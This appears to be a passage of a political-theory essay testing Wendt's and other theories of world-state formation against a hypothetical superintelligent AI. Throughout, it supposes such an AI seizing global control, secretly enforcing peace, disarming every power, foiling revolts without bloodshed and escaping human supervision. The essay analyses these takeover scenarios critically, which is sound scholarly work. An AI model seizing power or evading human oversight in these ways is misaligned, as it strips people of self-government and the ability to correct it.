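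Wendt's idea of sovereignty also draws on Schmitt. In the 2003 article he wrote that sovereignty is ultimately the ability to decide, without anyone else's agreement, that certain people are outside the community and that the state may kill them if necessary. The lecture *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt 2015) quotes Schmitt's formula "he is sovereign who decides the exception". A constitution settles ordinary questions, but somebody has to decide what to do when the rules give no clear answer. On the question of whom to fight, Wendt located American sovereignty in the executive branch, because it decides who is an enemy.

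A world state would require three changes. Countries would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats and start expecting to settle their disputes peacefully. They would have to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. And they would have to accept a common procedure for making binding decisions about the use of force. The first two changes would still leave each country free to withdraw. After the third, countries such as France and Brazil would be local parts of a larger state and no longer states in the strict sense.

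Very little else would have to change. Countries could keep their own taxes, schools and culture, and even their own armies, which would carry out the world state's decisions somewhat as NATO members carry out joint operations. Wendt thought a world state needed some process that produced binding decisions, but not a government in the sense of a single body with one leader whose word is final. A completed European Union that covered the whole world would qualify. But he insisted on the monopoly of force, because under any looser arrangement a great power could still attack whomever it liked.

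Wendt did not apply these marks to an AI, but they fit the background enforcer better than the other definitions do. His world state could confine itself to controlling organised violence, which is nearly all the enforcer does. The enforcer's secrecy still rules out legitimacy, as under Weber's definition, and it does not express the will of any "We". Even without collecting taxes, it would come close to meeting all four marks if it revealed itself and humanity adopted it as the means of carrying out common decisions about war.

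When an AI rules through existing governments, the French and Brazilian armies still look separate, but they act as a team because the AI directs both. By Schmitt's formula the AI is sovereign, since it decides what happens in cases the rules don't cover. By Wendt's definition it is not, because sovereignty is a right that a society grants, and no society has granted it to the AI. An AI that ruled openly could have that right if people accepted its laws. But they might still see it as their ruler and not as part of "us." It would then act as one agent without being the corporate actor Wendt had in mind.

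### The struggle for recognition

Theorists of international relations usually assume that states want security, power or wealth. Wendt, following the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, thinks that people and states also want recognition. To recognise someone is to accept that she matters, that there are limits on how you may treat her, and that you owe her reasons if you exceed them. Slaves lack this recognition, and so do enemies in a lawless world.

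Wendt distinguishes thin from thick recognition. Thin recognition is the legal standing of an independent person, which is the same for everybody. Thick recognition is respect for what makes someone special, and people have sought it on grounds ranging from great-power status to being God's chosen people. The struggle for thick recognition never ends, but a world state only requires that people pursue it without violence and under the law.

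When two parties recognise each other, each accepts rules that protect the other, and Wendt thinks this gradually makes them a group. European states recognised one another's sovereignty in 1648, at first perhaps only out of self-interest. This also made them members of a society with rules, which they were willing to defend together against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire.

Unequal recognition is less stable than equal recognition, for two reasons. First, people who resent their position obey half-heartedly, so their rulers have to devote more resources to force. The second reason comes from Hegel's story of the master and the slave. The master compels the slave to acknowledge him, but because he regards the slave as worthless, the acknowledgement is worth nothing to him. He can get the recognition he wants only from someone he recognises in return.

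Wendt therefore distinguishes a *Weberian state*, which has a monopoly of force that its subjects regard as rightful, from a *Hegelian state*, which also recognises all its members as equals and has an impartial judge to enforce their equality. France before the Revolution was a Weberian state in which peasants had some standing, but less than nobles. Such states have survived for centuries, but Wendt argues that they do not last for ever, and that humanity will get a Weberian world state only by creating a Hegelian one.

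Wendt's theory also holds that countries with no authority above them compete to build better weapons and copy their rivals' successes, which makes war more and more destructive. Wendt drew on the political scientist Daniel Deudney for this, but argued that fear of war was not enough to produce a world state, because nuclear powers can deter one another indefinitely and keep their independence. Their people also have to come to see themselves as one group. In an interview with Science 2.0, he called the struggle for recognition the most important driver of world state formation and gave technology a secondary role.

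It is hard to know how much recognition explains. In his lecture, Wendt counts al-Qaeda's campaign as a struggle for recognition, because its members believed they were protecting Islamic civilisation. In *What's Wrong With a World State*, a reply given at the same event, fellow political scientist Timothy Burns (2015) complained that scholars who follow Hegel hear a desire for recognition in everything Islamists say, and explain away their plain arguments against democracy and freedom. If people are fighting to make everyone obey God's law, equal standing under a secular law will not satisfy them. Wendt could call their demand a struggle for thick recognition, but that category can cover almost any grievance, so we can't use it to tell which grievances a world state would settle.

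### Five stages

Wendt's path to a world state has five stages. He meant them as problems that must be solved in a likely order, not a timetable, so countries might skip some.

In a *system of states*, countries are enemies and none has rights that the others respect. A much stronger country conquers its neighbour. Evenly matched countries wear each other out until they see that fighting is pointless and agree to recognise each other.

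They then form a *society of states*. Each accepts the others' right to exist, but they may still fight limited wars, for instance over a border province. These wars grow more expensive as weapons improve, and they kill people whom the enemy's government does not recognise at all. A soldier who dies to save her country from destruction is also defending her own standing as a citizen, but it is less clear what she gains by dying for a province. Wendt expects people to press this point on their leaders until they give up war. He thinks democracy might be enough to bring this about, but does not claim that it is necessary.

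In the third stage, *world society*, countries settle their disputes peacefully and individuals begin to have standing beyond their own countries. But nobody has a duty to help a victim of aggression, and a revolution might bring an aggressor to power at any time. Suppose France and Spain are at peace, and a hostile country threatens only France. If France fell, Spain would have an enemy on a border it no longer needed to guard. Spain therefore has a reason to defend France, and countries that commit to defending each other are more likely to survive than countries that do not.

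The result is *collective security*, in which all states defend any one that is attacked. Kant stopped at about this point, with a voluntary federation of states. Wendt thinks such an arrangement cannot last, because any member may leave and rearm. Each member also keeps the right to decide that another country's people no longer count. He wrote that "recognition that is not enforceable is in the end not really recognition at all", because it depends on the goodwill of whoever grants it.

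Wendt gave three reasons why countries would move from there to a *world state* rather than return to war. They would remember what the wars had been like. Countries that professed to recognise everybody would struggle to justify refusing to make that commitment binding. And the weak would keep demanding a guarantee.

The great powers are the main obstacle because they need a guarantee least and have the most freedom to lose. Wendt expected them to give way as destructive weapons spread to small countries and armed groups, and as middling countries joined together to balance them. A great power would then have to choose between growing threats and a law that bound it along with everyone else. The most difficult step in his argument therefore depends on weaker countries and armed groups being able to harm the great powers.

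Wendt thought a world state could prevent secession by force, but would last mainly because its members had no reason to leave. He thought people would join a larger group only if it respected the one they already had, so nationalists would not have to give up their nations. Without foreigners to compare themselves with, people could define themselves against their own violent past, as Abizadeh also suggested. Crime, poverty and pollution would remain, and people would still argue about them.

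### If one power conquers everyone

Wendt also considered a shorter route to a world state, in which one country in the first stage kept conquering others until none was left. The people it conquered might even come to think its rule legitimate, and that rule could be stable for some time. But unless the conqueror recognised them as full subjects, they would eventually try to break away, and the world would again contain rival states. If it did recognise them, a stable world state would exist at once, without the stages in between. Likewise, he said, if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, either their victims would have revolted and broken up the empire, or the Axis would have had to recognise them.

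An AI that took control of the Earth would be a conqueror of this kind, so Wendt's prediction appears to apply to it. The AI would either treat people as equals and found a lasting world state, or refuse and lose its empire. But the prediction rests on premises about conquerors, and Wendt had only human examples to go by.

Wendt assumed that a revolt can succeed, but a superintelligence that ruled openly and used machines as soldiers would not face a mutiny like the sepoys' in British India. It would also have no foreign enemy to arm the rebels.

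He also assumed that repression is expensive. An empire has to pay its garrisons, and it loses money when resentful workers do as little as they can. A superintelligence would still have to use energy and materials for surveillance and guards, but perhaps only a tiny share of what it had. If machines did all the work it needed, it would lose nothing when people stopped working. His assumption holds much better for an AI that ruled through existing governments, which would still need human officials.

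The premise about the master's need for esteem is the most doubtful. Hegel thought that people become selves only through one another, and so need acknowledgement from someone they respect. There is no general reason to expect this of an AI. It might want only that nobody interfere with its plans, and people's fear would serve that purpose as well as their respect. Its builders could have given it a goal of winning people's approval, but if it only wanted people to say that they approved, threats would be enough. If it wanted approval freely given, it would have to leave people free to withhold it, which is close to what Hegel's master learns.

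The theory also assumes that the conquered go on wanting recognition. Wendt admitted that people may learn to think they do not deserve it, or never imagine that someone like them could have it. But he held that they still have an interest in it, and will struggle for it once something makes them aware of that interest. A ruler with better social skills than any human being might prevent them from ever becoming aware of it.

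### A revolt that cannot succeed

Suppose an AI rules openly. It feeds and houses everyone, but it gives nobody a vote, a court that can overrule it, or any promise it cannot take back. The baker in Lyon and ten thousand others plan to seize a data centre outside the city. The AI learns the date from their messages. That morning their vans do not start and the gates stay shut, and by noon everyone has gone home. Nobody is hurt or punished. When they call a general strike, machines do their work. They try to seize the data centre again the next year, and the AI stops them the same way.

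Even if everyone in Lyon wants recognition as badly as Wendt supposes, their discontent does not make the AI's rule unstable, because nothing they do can change it. The AI does not tire of the contest, as an evenly matched enemy would, or miss their esteem. Wendt describes an end-state as a condition that nothing inside the system will upset, so the AI's rule could be one, though not the one he predicted.

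If the people of Lyon regard the AI as a jailer, it is not a state by Wendt's definition, and the world would permanently have no state at the top. If they come to think its rule is rightful, it could be a Weberian world state that never becomes a Hegelian one. Wendt said such a state could not last.

A defender of Wendt could argue that, given enough time, a revolt would almost certainly succeed, but this assumes that the AI never learns. If a revolt had a 1 per cent chance of success in every century, the chance that at least one would succeed within 500 centuries would be over 99 per cent. If the AI instead halved the rebels' chances every century, starting from the same 1 per cent, the total chance of a successful revolt over all future time would be less than 2 per cent. A superintelligence would more plausibly get better at ruling with practice, whereas the people who run an empire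 tend to forget what its founders knew.

Another defence is that such an AI would be an outside shock, like the asteroid, which Wendt's theory never claimed to cover. His own argument that military technology comes from inside the system weakens this defence. He argues that countries without an authority above them build ever more powerful weapons because they fear one another. If they built a superintelligence for the same reason, the competition that was supposed to lead to a world state of equals would have led to permanent rule over people who lack recognition.

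The example contradicts the claim that a world state is inevitable, but it is consistent with a weaker claim. A world state of equals may be the only lasting outcome unless a ruler can make revolt hopeless, do so with few resources, and do without the regard of its subjects. Every human conqueror so far has failed to meet at least one of these conditions. A human dictator with an army of loyal machines might meet the first two and still want to be admired, so Hegel's argument would partly apply to him.

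### Shannon's objection

In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), the political scientist Vaughn Shannon agreed with Wendt that a world state was possible but denied that it was inevitable. Wendt had helped to found constructivism, a school of thought which holds that institutions shape what people do and that people can in turn change the institutions. On this view, nothing in human history is bound to happen. Shannon accused Wendt of abandoning constructivism, since in Wendt's theory anarchy, recognition and increasingly destructive weapons bring about a world state whether or not anybody intends it. The theory also depends on people choosing to struggle, which Shannon thought was inconsistent with the claim that a world state is inevitable.

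Wendt tried to answer this kind of criticism in advance. In 2003 he argued that people choose the route to a world state and are responsible for how well they live along the way. Countries would lose the freedom to make war alone but could do things together that they cannot do now. He added that people who believed in a coming world state could hasten it by acting on that belief, but warned that they might also use it to justify war on those who disagreed. He named Nazism and Bolshevism among the horrors that such faith had produced.

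In his published reply to Shannon (Shannon and Wendt 2005), Wendt credits teleological thinking with three benefits. It makes people aware of how their everyday actions help or hinder the eventual outcome, gives them hope that a world state will one day exist, and encourages the belief that groups, like individuals, can decide their own fate. These are reasons to think the idea does people good, but someone could accept all three and still doubt that history has only one destination.

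The prospect of a governing superintelligence strengthens Shannon's side of the argument. In Wendt's theory, people can affect how a world state comes about and how quickly, but not the final outcome. The few people who decided whether to build such an AI, and what goals to give it, could affect the outcome itself, and perhaps nobody could correct them afterwards. Tatum (2012), in *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, discusses a milder form of this problem, in which feedback makes institutions hard to change once they are in place. People still sometimes manage to change human institutions, but under an AI like the one in Lyon they might have no way to do so.

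### From inevitable to morally necessary

By 2015 Wendt had come to think that his explanation needed a moral argument. He told an audience at Hiram College in Ohio that a world state was still inevitable, but partly because it was *right*. Even if every country became a peaceful liberal democracy, Wendt argued, their principles would conflict with their independence, and the conflict would eventually push them into a world state.

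One of those principles is that all human beings have the same basic rights, including the right not to be killed arbitrarily. Wendt argued that if the American government lost control of a gang-ridden district of Cleveland, sent in the army and killed hundreds of bystanders, those in charge would face serious consequences. But when the United States invaded Iraq and killed thousands of civilians, the victims' families had nobody to appeal to. He made a similar argument about immigration controls, which give a child born in Bangladesh far worse chances than one born in America, though neither chose where to be born.

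The other principle is that power should be accountable to the people it affects. American decisions affect Canadians, but Canadians have no vote in American elections. One answer is that Americans have formed a people and may govern themselves as they like. Wendt replied that somebody first had to decide who counted as an American, and the outsiders affected by that decision had no say in it. He concluded that only humanity as a whole could draw such boundaries democratically. Humanity could then divide into separate peoples, as long as everyone had taken part in the decision.

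Wendt expected the United States to resist and conceded that nobody could force it to join. He relied instead on Hegel's argument about the master and the slave. Like the master, Americans want other people's recognition, but recognition that they compel "is not really recognition at all". Wendt thought they would eventually prefer joining to living with this contradiction. An AI whose builders had given it liberal and democratic values might follow the same reasoning and give up power, but an AI with other goals could understand the argument and have no reason to act on it.

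In the lecture, Wendt also answered the fear that a world state would be despotic. He first replied that it would not be created by force. If the United States could not conquer the world with its present military superiority, he doubted that anybody could. He expected countries to join gradually and voluntarily, after insisting on checks and balances. This reply is fair if only countries could be conquerors. It does not apply to an AI project like the one Forethought described, which might disarm every other power without bloodshed and would not have to bargain with anyone.

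Wendt's moral argument implies that everyone on Earth would need a say in setting up an AI governor, because it would affect everyone. The AI would have to answer to the people it harmed for any use of force, and it could not be the judge in its own case. Ruling kindly would not satisfy Wendt or Pettit. Wendt objected that in a world of peaceful democracies, each would keep the right to kill foreigners even if none ever wanted to use it, and a kind AI would only replace about 190 unaccountable powers with one.

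To meet these demands, the AI would have to be subject to a human body that could overrule it and enforce its decision. That body would then decide the exception, and humanity would have a world state with an AI as its government or its staff. But people might not be able to supervise a superintelligence, since Rost's doubts about judging what one cannot understand would apply to this body too. In that case the body's authority would be only formal, and the AI would in practice judge itself.

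Burns would not want even a world state that met all these conditions. He expected it to become what Kant called a soulless despotism, because he thought people learn courage, honesty and self-command from particular traditions they love, and a state for all of humanity would have to erode those traditions. He quoted Churchill's hope in 1940 that people would remember Britain's "finest hour", and said that a world without enemies would have no such hours. He also denied that better technology answers Kant's objection. Technology can carry messages and orders across any distance, but he thought that it does not make the people who receive them into a community and that it may increase the danger that they will stop governing themselves.

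The last of these worries seems the most serious for AI rule. Wendt wants everyone to have a voice in decisions that affect them, which an accountable AI might give them, but Burns wants people to do the governing themselves. The baker could have an equal vote on who supervises the AI and a right to appeal against anything it did to her, and still live in a city where for a hundred years no human had run a school, judged a case or settled a quarrel between neighbours.

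## Other theories of world-state formation, and which still apply to an AI

Wendt's world state depends on people's demand for respect, which a ruler that nobody can resist may be able to ignore. Other writers have thought that fear, conquest, the cost of armies or a sense of fellowship could unite the world. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, in *The Circumscription Theory*, divides theories of how states began into voluntaristic ones, in which communities peacefully give up their independence because they expect to gain from it, and coercive ones, in which somebody forces them to give it up. The five accounts below include both kinds, and all were written with human rulers in mind, so the verdicts on an AI are inferences.

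### A contract among armed states

Hobbes thought that people with no common power over them live in fear, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Each therefore has a reason to give up force if the rest do the same, and to let one sovereign protect them all. Hobbes did not extend this argument to states. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought that rulers who threatened one another still protected their subjects' work and trade, so life under them was bearable. He also thought that leagues between states could be useful while they lasted.

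Nuclear weapons weaken Hobbes's reason for not extending his argument to a world government, since a war between governments could now kill most of their subjects within hours. The philosopher Gregory Kavka named the resulting case for a world state the Nuclear World Government Argument in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (Sætra, 2022) also argues for a world government from Hobbes's premises.

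Two problems stand in the way of such a contract. One is that nobody will disarm first. A world government has to be stronger than its members, so they must hand over their weapons, but a country that does so early is at the mercy of those that wait. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic weapons. It failed, and both superpowers went on building bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had suggested a way around the problem. *Russell’s View of Life Without World Government* quotes his opinion that the easiest way to get international government was for one state to become so strong that no other would quarrel with it. He thought that state might then, for its own purposes, forbid the others to fight each other. Russell backed away from the idea of uniting the world by force once the Soviet Union had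 nuclear weapons too.

The enforcers would also be a threat to one another. A police officer with a pistol can do only limited harm to the rest of the force, but a submarine crew with nuclear missiles can destroy a capital. If American, Chinese and Indian officers jointly guarded the world's arsenal, each group would worry that another might seize it and would be tempted to hide a few warheads as insurance. The officers would then be in the same state of nature that their governments had tried to leave.

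A single AI that controlled the whole arsenal would largely remove this second problem, because there would be no officers with loyalties of their own. It would also make disarmament easier, since it could disable every country's missiles at the same time and nobody would have to go first. But the rivalry could shift to the period when people were building the AI. Chinese and American engineers would each want proof that the other side had not given it hidden instructions, and each side would have a motive to add its own. If every country built its own AI enforcer, the AIs would threaten one another much as the officers did.

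People would still have reason to fear a single, well-guarded enforcer. John Locke complained that Hobbes's subjects protected themselves against polecats and foxes (each other) but thought it safe to be devoured by lions (the sovereign). An AI that ended the rivalry among enforcers would pose the same danger as the sovereign, on a larger scale.

A superintelligence might also have no need of a contract. Hobbes's people bargain because they are roughly equal. In the chapter of *Leviathan* on God's right to rule, he wrote that if any man had had irresistible power, there would have been no reason why he should not rule everyone at his own discretion. A superintelligence might come close to having such power.

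Hobbes also thought that a conqueror could become the sovereign of the defeated if they promised obedience in return for their lives and liberty, and he held that a promise made out of fear is still binding. In his view, captives in chains have promised nothing and may kill their captor. By this reasoning, the people of Lyon would be the open ruler's subjects if it relied on their promise to obey, but closer to captives if it relied entirely on locks and machines. The background enforcer asks for no promise, so Hobbes's contract can explain why governments might set up an AI ruler, or why people might submit to one, but not how an AI could come to rule without asking anyone.

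### Deadlier weapons and larger states

According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Deudney argues that smaller political units have always merged into larger ones when technology made violence between them unsustainable. A walled town could protect its people from raiders with spears but not from bombers. Nuclear missiles can reach any country from any other, so by his argument no unit smaller than the whole planet can now keep its people safe. Unlike Wendt, Deudney does not think a world government is inevitable, because countries may put up with the danger until they have a nuclear war.

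It is less clear that weapons have enlarged states in the past. A popular example is the cannon, which is supposed to have made barons' castles useless and kings supreme. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly rejected the economist Richard Bean's version of this theory in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). New fortifications quickly offset the improvements in artillery, and sieges with large guns and infantry became common only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, too late to explain the growth in states that Bean dated to before 1600. Tilly also doubted that states had grown much, since the Habsburg Empire had broken up while Poland and Russia remained large but loosely organised. He did accept that the new fortifications were expensive and so favoured rulers with more people and trade to tax, which means artillery may have helped large states mainly by raising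 the cost of defence.

Deudney's argument depends on people recognising the danger and creating an authority to deal with it, which they may not do even if they need one. The need for protection also does not settle what form the protection should take. Deudney proposed a world republic that divides and restrains power, as the founders of the United States tried to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he has since called a top-down world state impractical and argued for rules of mutual restraint instead. So even a leading advocate of the security argument does not think that the danger requires one supreme ruler.

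People would still need security under an AI, and the AI might need it too. A missile can destroy a data centre as easily as a city, and a rival AI might be a greater danger. An AI with almost any long-term goal would therefore have a reason to control dangerous weapons everywhere, and it could do so without waiting for a treaty. The need for security would explain why the AI's power covered the whole world, but it gives the AI no reason to write a tax code or open a court, so an AI that governed only for security would be almost exactly the background enforcer.

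However, an AI that protects itself may not protect people. A ban on all long-range missiles would make both the data centre and Lyon safer, but a missile shield around the data centre would not protect Lyon. Human rulers have usually had to defend the towns and farms that supplied them, but an AI might not need to.

Deudney also hoped that a world government could avoid tyranny because it would have no foreign enemies. Governments have often used threats from abroad to justify heavy taxes, conscription and martial law, and a world government could not plausibly do so. This reasoning applies poorly to an AI. An AI that banned rival AIs would always have a possible enemy, since somebody might be building one in secret, and it could use that possibility to justify searching every building on Earth.

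### Carneiro's shrinking number of political units

Wendt supports his prediction with Carneiro's 1978 estimate of 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and fewer than 200 today. Carneiro's 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, gave slightly different figures of about half a million in 1500 BC and 193 now. The early figures are rough because nobody counted villages at the time, but the fall is so large that an error of a hundred thousand would hardly matter.

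Carneiro explained the origin of states by conquest in places where the losers could not escape. In 1953 he began fieldwork with the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who lived in a single independent village of about 145 people. Their farming produced more food for the same land or labour than that of the Inca, who ruled an empire of some ten million. So neither a food surplus nor war, which both regions had, could be enough to create a state. Carneiro concluded that geography made the difference. A defeated village in Amazonia could move and clear another patch of forest, but on the coast of Peru the farmland lay in narrow valleys between desert, mountains and sea, so the defeated had to stay and submit. The winners came to rule several villages, then a valley, then other valleys.

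*Early State Formation* argues that Carneiro reversed cause and effect, and that wars of conquest resulted from the rise of chiefdoms and states. It also mentions a suggestion that the Olmec of ancient Mexico came together voluntarily around a shared belief. If so, conquest does not fully explain why the number of political units fell.

In an interview published with his lecture, Carneiro called the trend towards a world state irresistible, and said that one would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands" to develop if it happened. The range needs to be wide because the same two endpoints fit very different curves. Suppose there were 600,000 political units in 1000 BC and 200 in AD 2000. If the number fell by a constant percentage each year, it halved about every 260 years and would reach one around the year 4000. If it fell by a constant amount, about 200 units a year, it should have reached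 one in 2001.

The recent trend has also been toward more states. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. Some of the new members were old countries that joined late, such as Switzerland, but most became independent when the European empires and later the Soviet Union broke up. Wendt acknowledges this increase but still finds the long decline striking. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* describes a cycle in which one power grows large and then declines, with an occasional surge that produces a power larger than any before it. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, used 289 archaeological cases to forecast political integration. But even with a very long record, we cannot tell whether the break-up of empires since 1945 has paused the decline or ended it.

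In Carneiro's account, the role of people is clearest when a conqueror has to keep control of what he has won. The chief of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, left the chiefs he had defeated in office because it was convenient. When Spanish soldiers visited in about 1560, one of those chiefs had stopped paying tribute, and the soldiers helped bring him back under control. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia when the English arrived, avoided this problem by replacing local chiefs with his own brothers and sons. Larger kingdoms later appointed specialised officials and then created whole departments.

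Conquest would still work for an AI, perhaps better than for any human ruler. If governments or companies raced to build superintelligence, the winner might be able to absorb the rest, and the losers would have nowhere on Earth to flee, like the defeated villagers in Carneiro's Peruvian valleys. Carneiro thought that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily, but a project that could disarm every other power could take it without their consent.

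But the part of his account that explains how conquest leads to administration may not apply to an AI. Powhatan needed his brothers because he could not be in 163 villages at once, but an AI could. An AI that ruled through existing governments would be more like the chief of Coosa, who left defeated rulers in office, but it would have less to fear from them if it could foresee every rebellion.

### Tilly: war, taxes and bargaining

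Tilly compared European state-making to organised crime because many governments, like racketeers, have created a danger and then charged people for protection from it. But his explanation of how states acquired their institutions starts with the cost of war.

Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live on the income from royal property and to levy taxes only for war. Wars then became far more expensive, and kings paid for them by borrowing. In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris to fight the emperor Charles V. By 1595 the French national debt was 300 million francs, and by 1715 it was about 3 billion, or eighteen years of royal revenue. To repay such debts, kings needed regular taxes, and to collect them they needed assessors, accountants and courts. Tilly thought they built these institutions to win wars, and that hardly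 any of them intended to create a state.

Where taxpayers and conscripts resisted strongly, rulers made concessions such as guaranteed rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which limited what later rulers could do. Tilly traced both the power of European states and some of the limits on it to rulers' need for money and men.

He added that, in general, the more an activity costs a ruler, the larger the organisation it leaves behind. Brandenburg-Prussia built an enormous bureaucracy because it tried to match the armies of bigger neighbours from a small population. England managed with a small one because it could tax abundant trade.

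Tilly supported his argument with the contrasting case of countries that became independent in the twentieth century. Many received their weapons and training from abroad, often from the United States or the Soviet Union, so their armies did not have to bargain with the population for supplies and could overshadow every other organisation in the country. Tilly warned that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", and offered it as a simplified model drawn mainly from western Europe.

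A ruler that needed neither taxes nor soldiers from its people would be in a stronger position than those armies. Carvalho describes how AI might free the human elites who control it from such needs. He points out that even a feudal lord depended on a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and the peasants who grew his food, and owed them protection in return. European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up some of their wealth and power partly because strikes and riots could stop production. If machines did the work, and AI surveillance made revolt less likely, elites would lose both reasons to compromise.

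The state could lose its income at the same time. Carvalho imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. The family pays tax on its profits and payroll, and again when it spends the money. If it converts the factory to make robots that farm its land and run its household, there are no wages or sales left to tax. People who had lost their jobs would need more help from the government just as it became less able to pay for that help. Carvalho doubts that elites who no longer needed workers would support a universal basic income.

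Carvalho sets aside the case of an AI that escapes human control, but his argument seems to apply to it too. If its machines supplied all the electricity, chips and land it wanted, it would not have to bargain with anyone. It could take a power station, and Tilly would still count that as extraction, since he included outright plunder. The open ruler might tax the baker in Lyon to discourage waste or to share out goods, but it would not have to offer her a vote in return.

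Tilly's rule also suggests that an AI able to control the world with few resources would create little organisation. People would face overwhelming force exercised through hardly any offices, which fits the background enforcer better than a state.

States funded by oil and gas are a partial counterexample. Qatar does not tax wages, yet it has ministries, courts and police. This shows that a state can last without bargaining over taxes, but not that one would form without it. Qatar's rulers also need people to run the ministries.

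An AI whose power grew slowly might have to bargain at first. As long as it depended on miners, electricians and chip factory workers, they could refuse to work until it accepted an independent court. European rulers found such concessions hard to take back because they needed money and soldiers again in the next war. The AI would need the workers only until it had enough robots. After that, the court would last only if the AI chose to keep its promise or the workers had won a means of enforcement that it could not remove.

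### A world community before a world state

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau were American realists, who believed that states compete for power because no authority stands above them. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, they concluded around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but they could not say how to get one when the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to it.

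They saw the lack of a world community as the deeper obstacle. Most people obey most laws without seeing a police officer, partly because they feel that the laws belong to a society they are part of. Niebuhr thought that humanity was far less integrated than a world government would require. If one formed anyway, it would have to rule by authoritarian methods, because it could not count on people's loyalty.

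Morgenthau made a similar argument in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). He said that Americans already shared a language and political tradition when they adopted their constitution, so the constitution gave a new government to an existing community. A world state created by conquest would have no such community, and Morgenthau called it "a totalitarian monster resting on feet of clay". It could keep the peace only if millions of soldiers and police stayed disciplined and loyal while they held down an unwilling humanity.

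Tilly rejected the view that shared norms bring governments into being, and thought that coercion fitted the European record better. Governments have sometimes created a community after they were formed. When Italy united in 1861, probably no more than one Italian in ten spoke Italian. Schools and military service helped to spread the language and the idea of being Italian. But the new Italian state already had officers and teachers who believed in it, and a world state would need such people in nearly every country.

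A world state without a world community would depend on soldiers and police, who might desert or change sides. An AI with its own robots would not need them, so a world community would no longer be a condition for ruling the world.

Niebuhr's warning about authoritarian methods still applies, however, and an AI may make it more serious. A human world government that lacked people's loyalty would have a strong reason to earn it, but an AI could govern without it and leave humanity as divided as before. Two hostile peoples might live peacefully for centuries because machines kept them apart, without ever learning to settle a dispute. If the machines failed, they could be at war within days.

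An AI that ruled through existing governments would still depend on communities, but national communities would be enough, so nobody would have to feel like a citizen of the world.

### Why power gathers and why it takes the form of a state

Deudney and Carneiro mainly explain why power becomes concentrated. They say much less about what form the winner must take. A protector might control only missiles, and Powhatan ruled many villages through his relatives without creating what Carneiro would call a state. Tilly explains why European rulers ended up with tax offices, courts and assemblies, while Niebuhr and Morgenthau explain why a government can usually rely on obedience without constant force. Hobbes's contract partly explains both why power becomes concentrated and what form it takes, since frightened people give one power control over force and also authorise it to act in their name.

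For human rulers these two processes have been hard to separate. A king who wanted to defeat his neighbours needed money, and to collect it year after year he needed officials and some cooperation from the people who paid. Rulers who could not build such an organisation tended to lose to those who could, so power gathered in states. An AI could win without taxpayers, officials or willing subjects, and then these pressures would not force it to build a state. It might still publish laws and open courts because its builders had wanted it to, or because it found them useful.

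| Account | What drives it | Where it relies on people | If an AI holds power without them | What it mainly explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract (Hobbes) | Fear of one another | Rough equals agree to obey one power | Can explain why people set up an AI or submit to it, but not a seizure of power | Both concentration and form |
| Security need (Deudney) | Weapons outgrow the units that protect people | Governments see the danger and build a common authority | Survives as the AI's own reason to control weapons, with no guarantee that it protects people | Concentration |
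| Competition (Carneiro) | Conquest where losers cannot flee | Relatives and officials hold what the conqueror has won | Conquest survives, but the need for an administration may not | Concentration |
| War and taxation (Tilly) | The cost of armies | Taxpayers and conscripts bargain with rulers | Mostly fails, except while the AI still needs human workers | Form |
| Shared community (Niebuhr and Morgenthau) | Loyalty to a common society | Citizens obey willingly, and soldiers and police stay loyal | Fails as a condition for ruling, but survives as a warning about how the AI would rule | Form |
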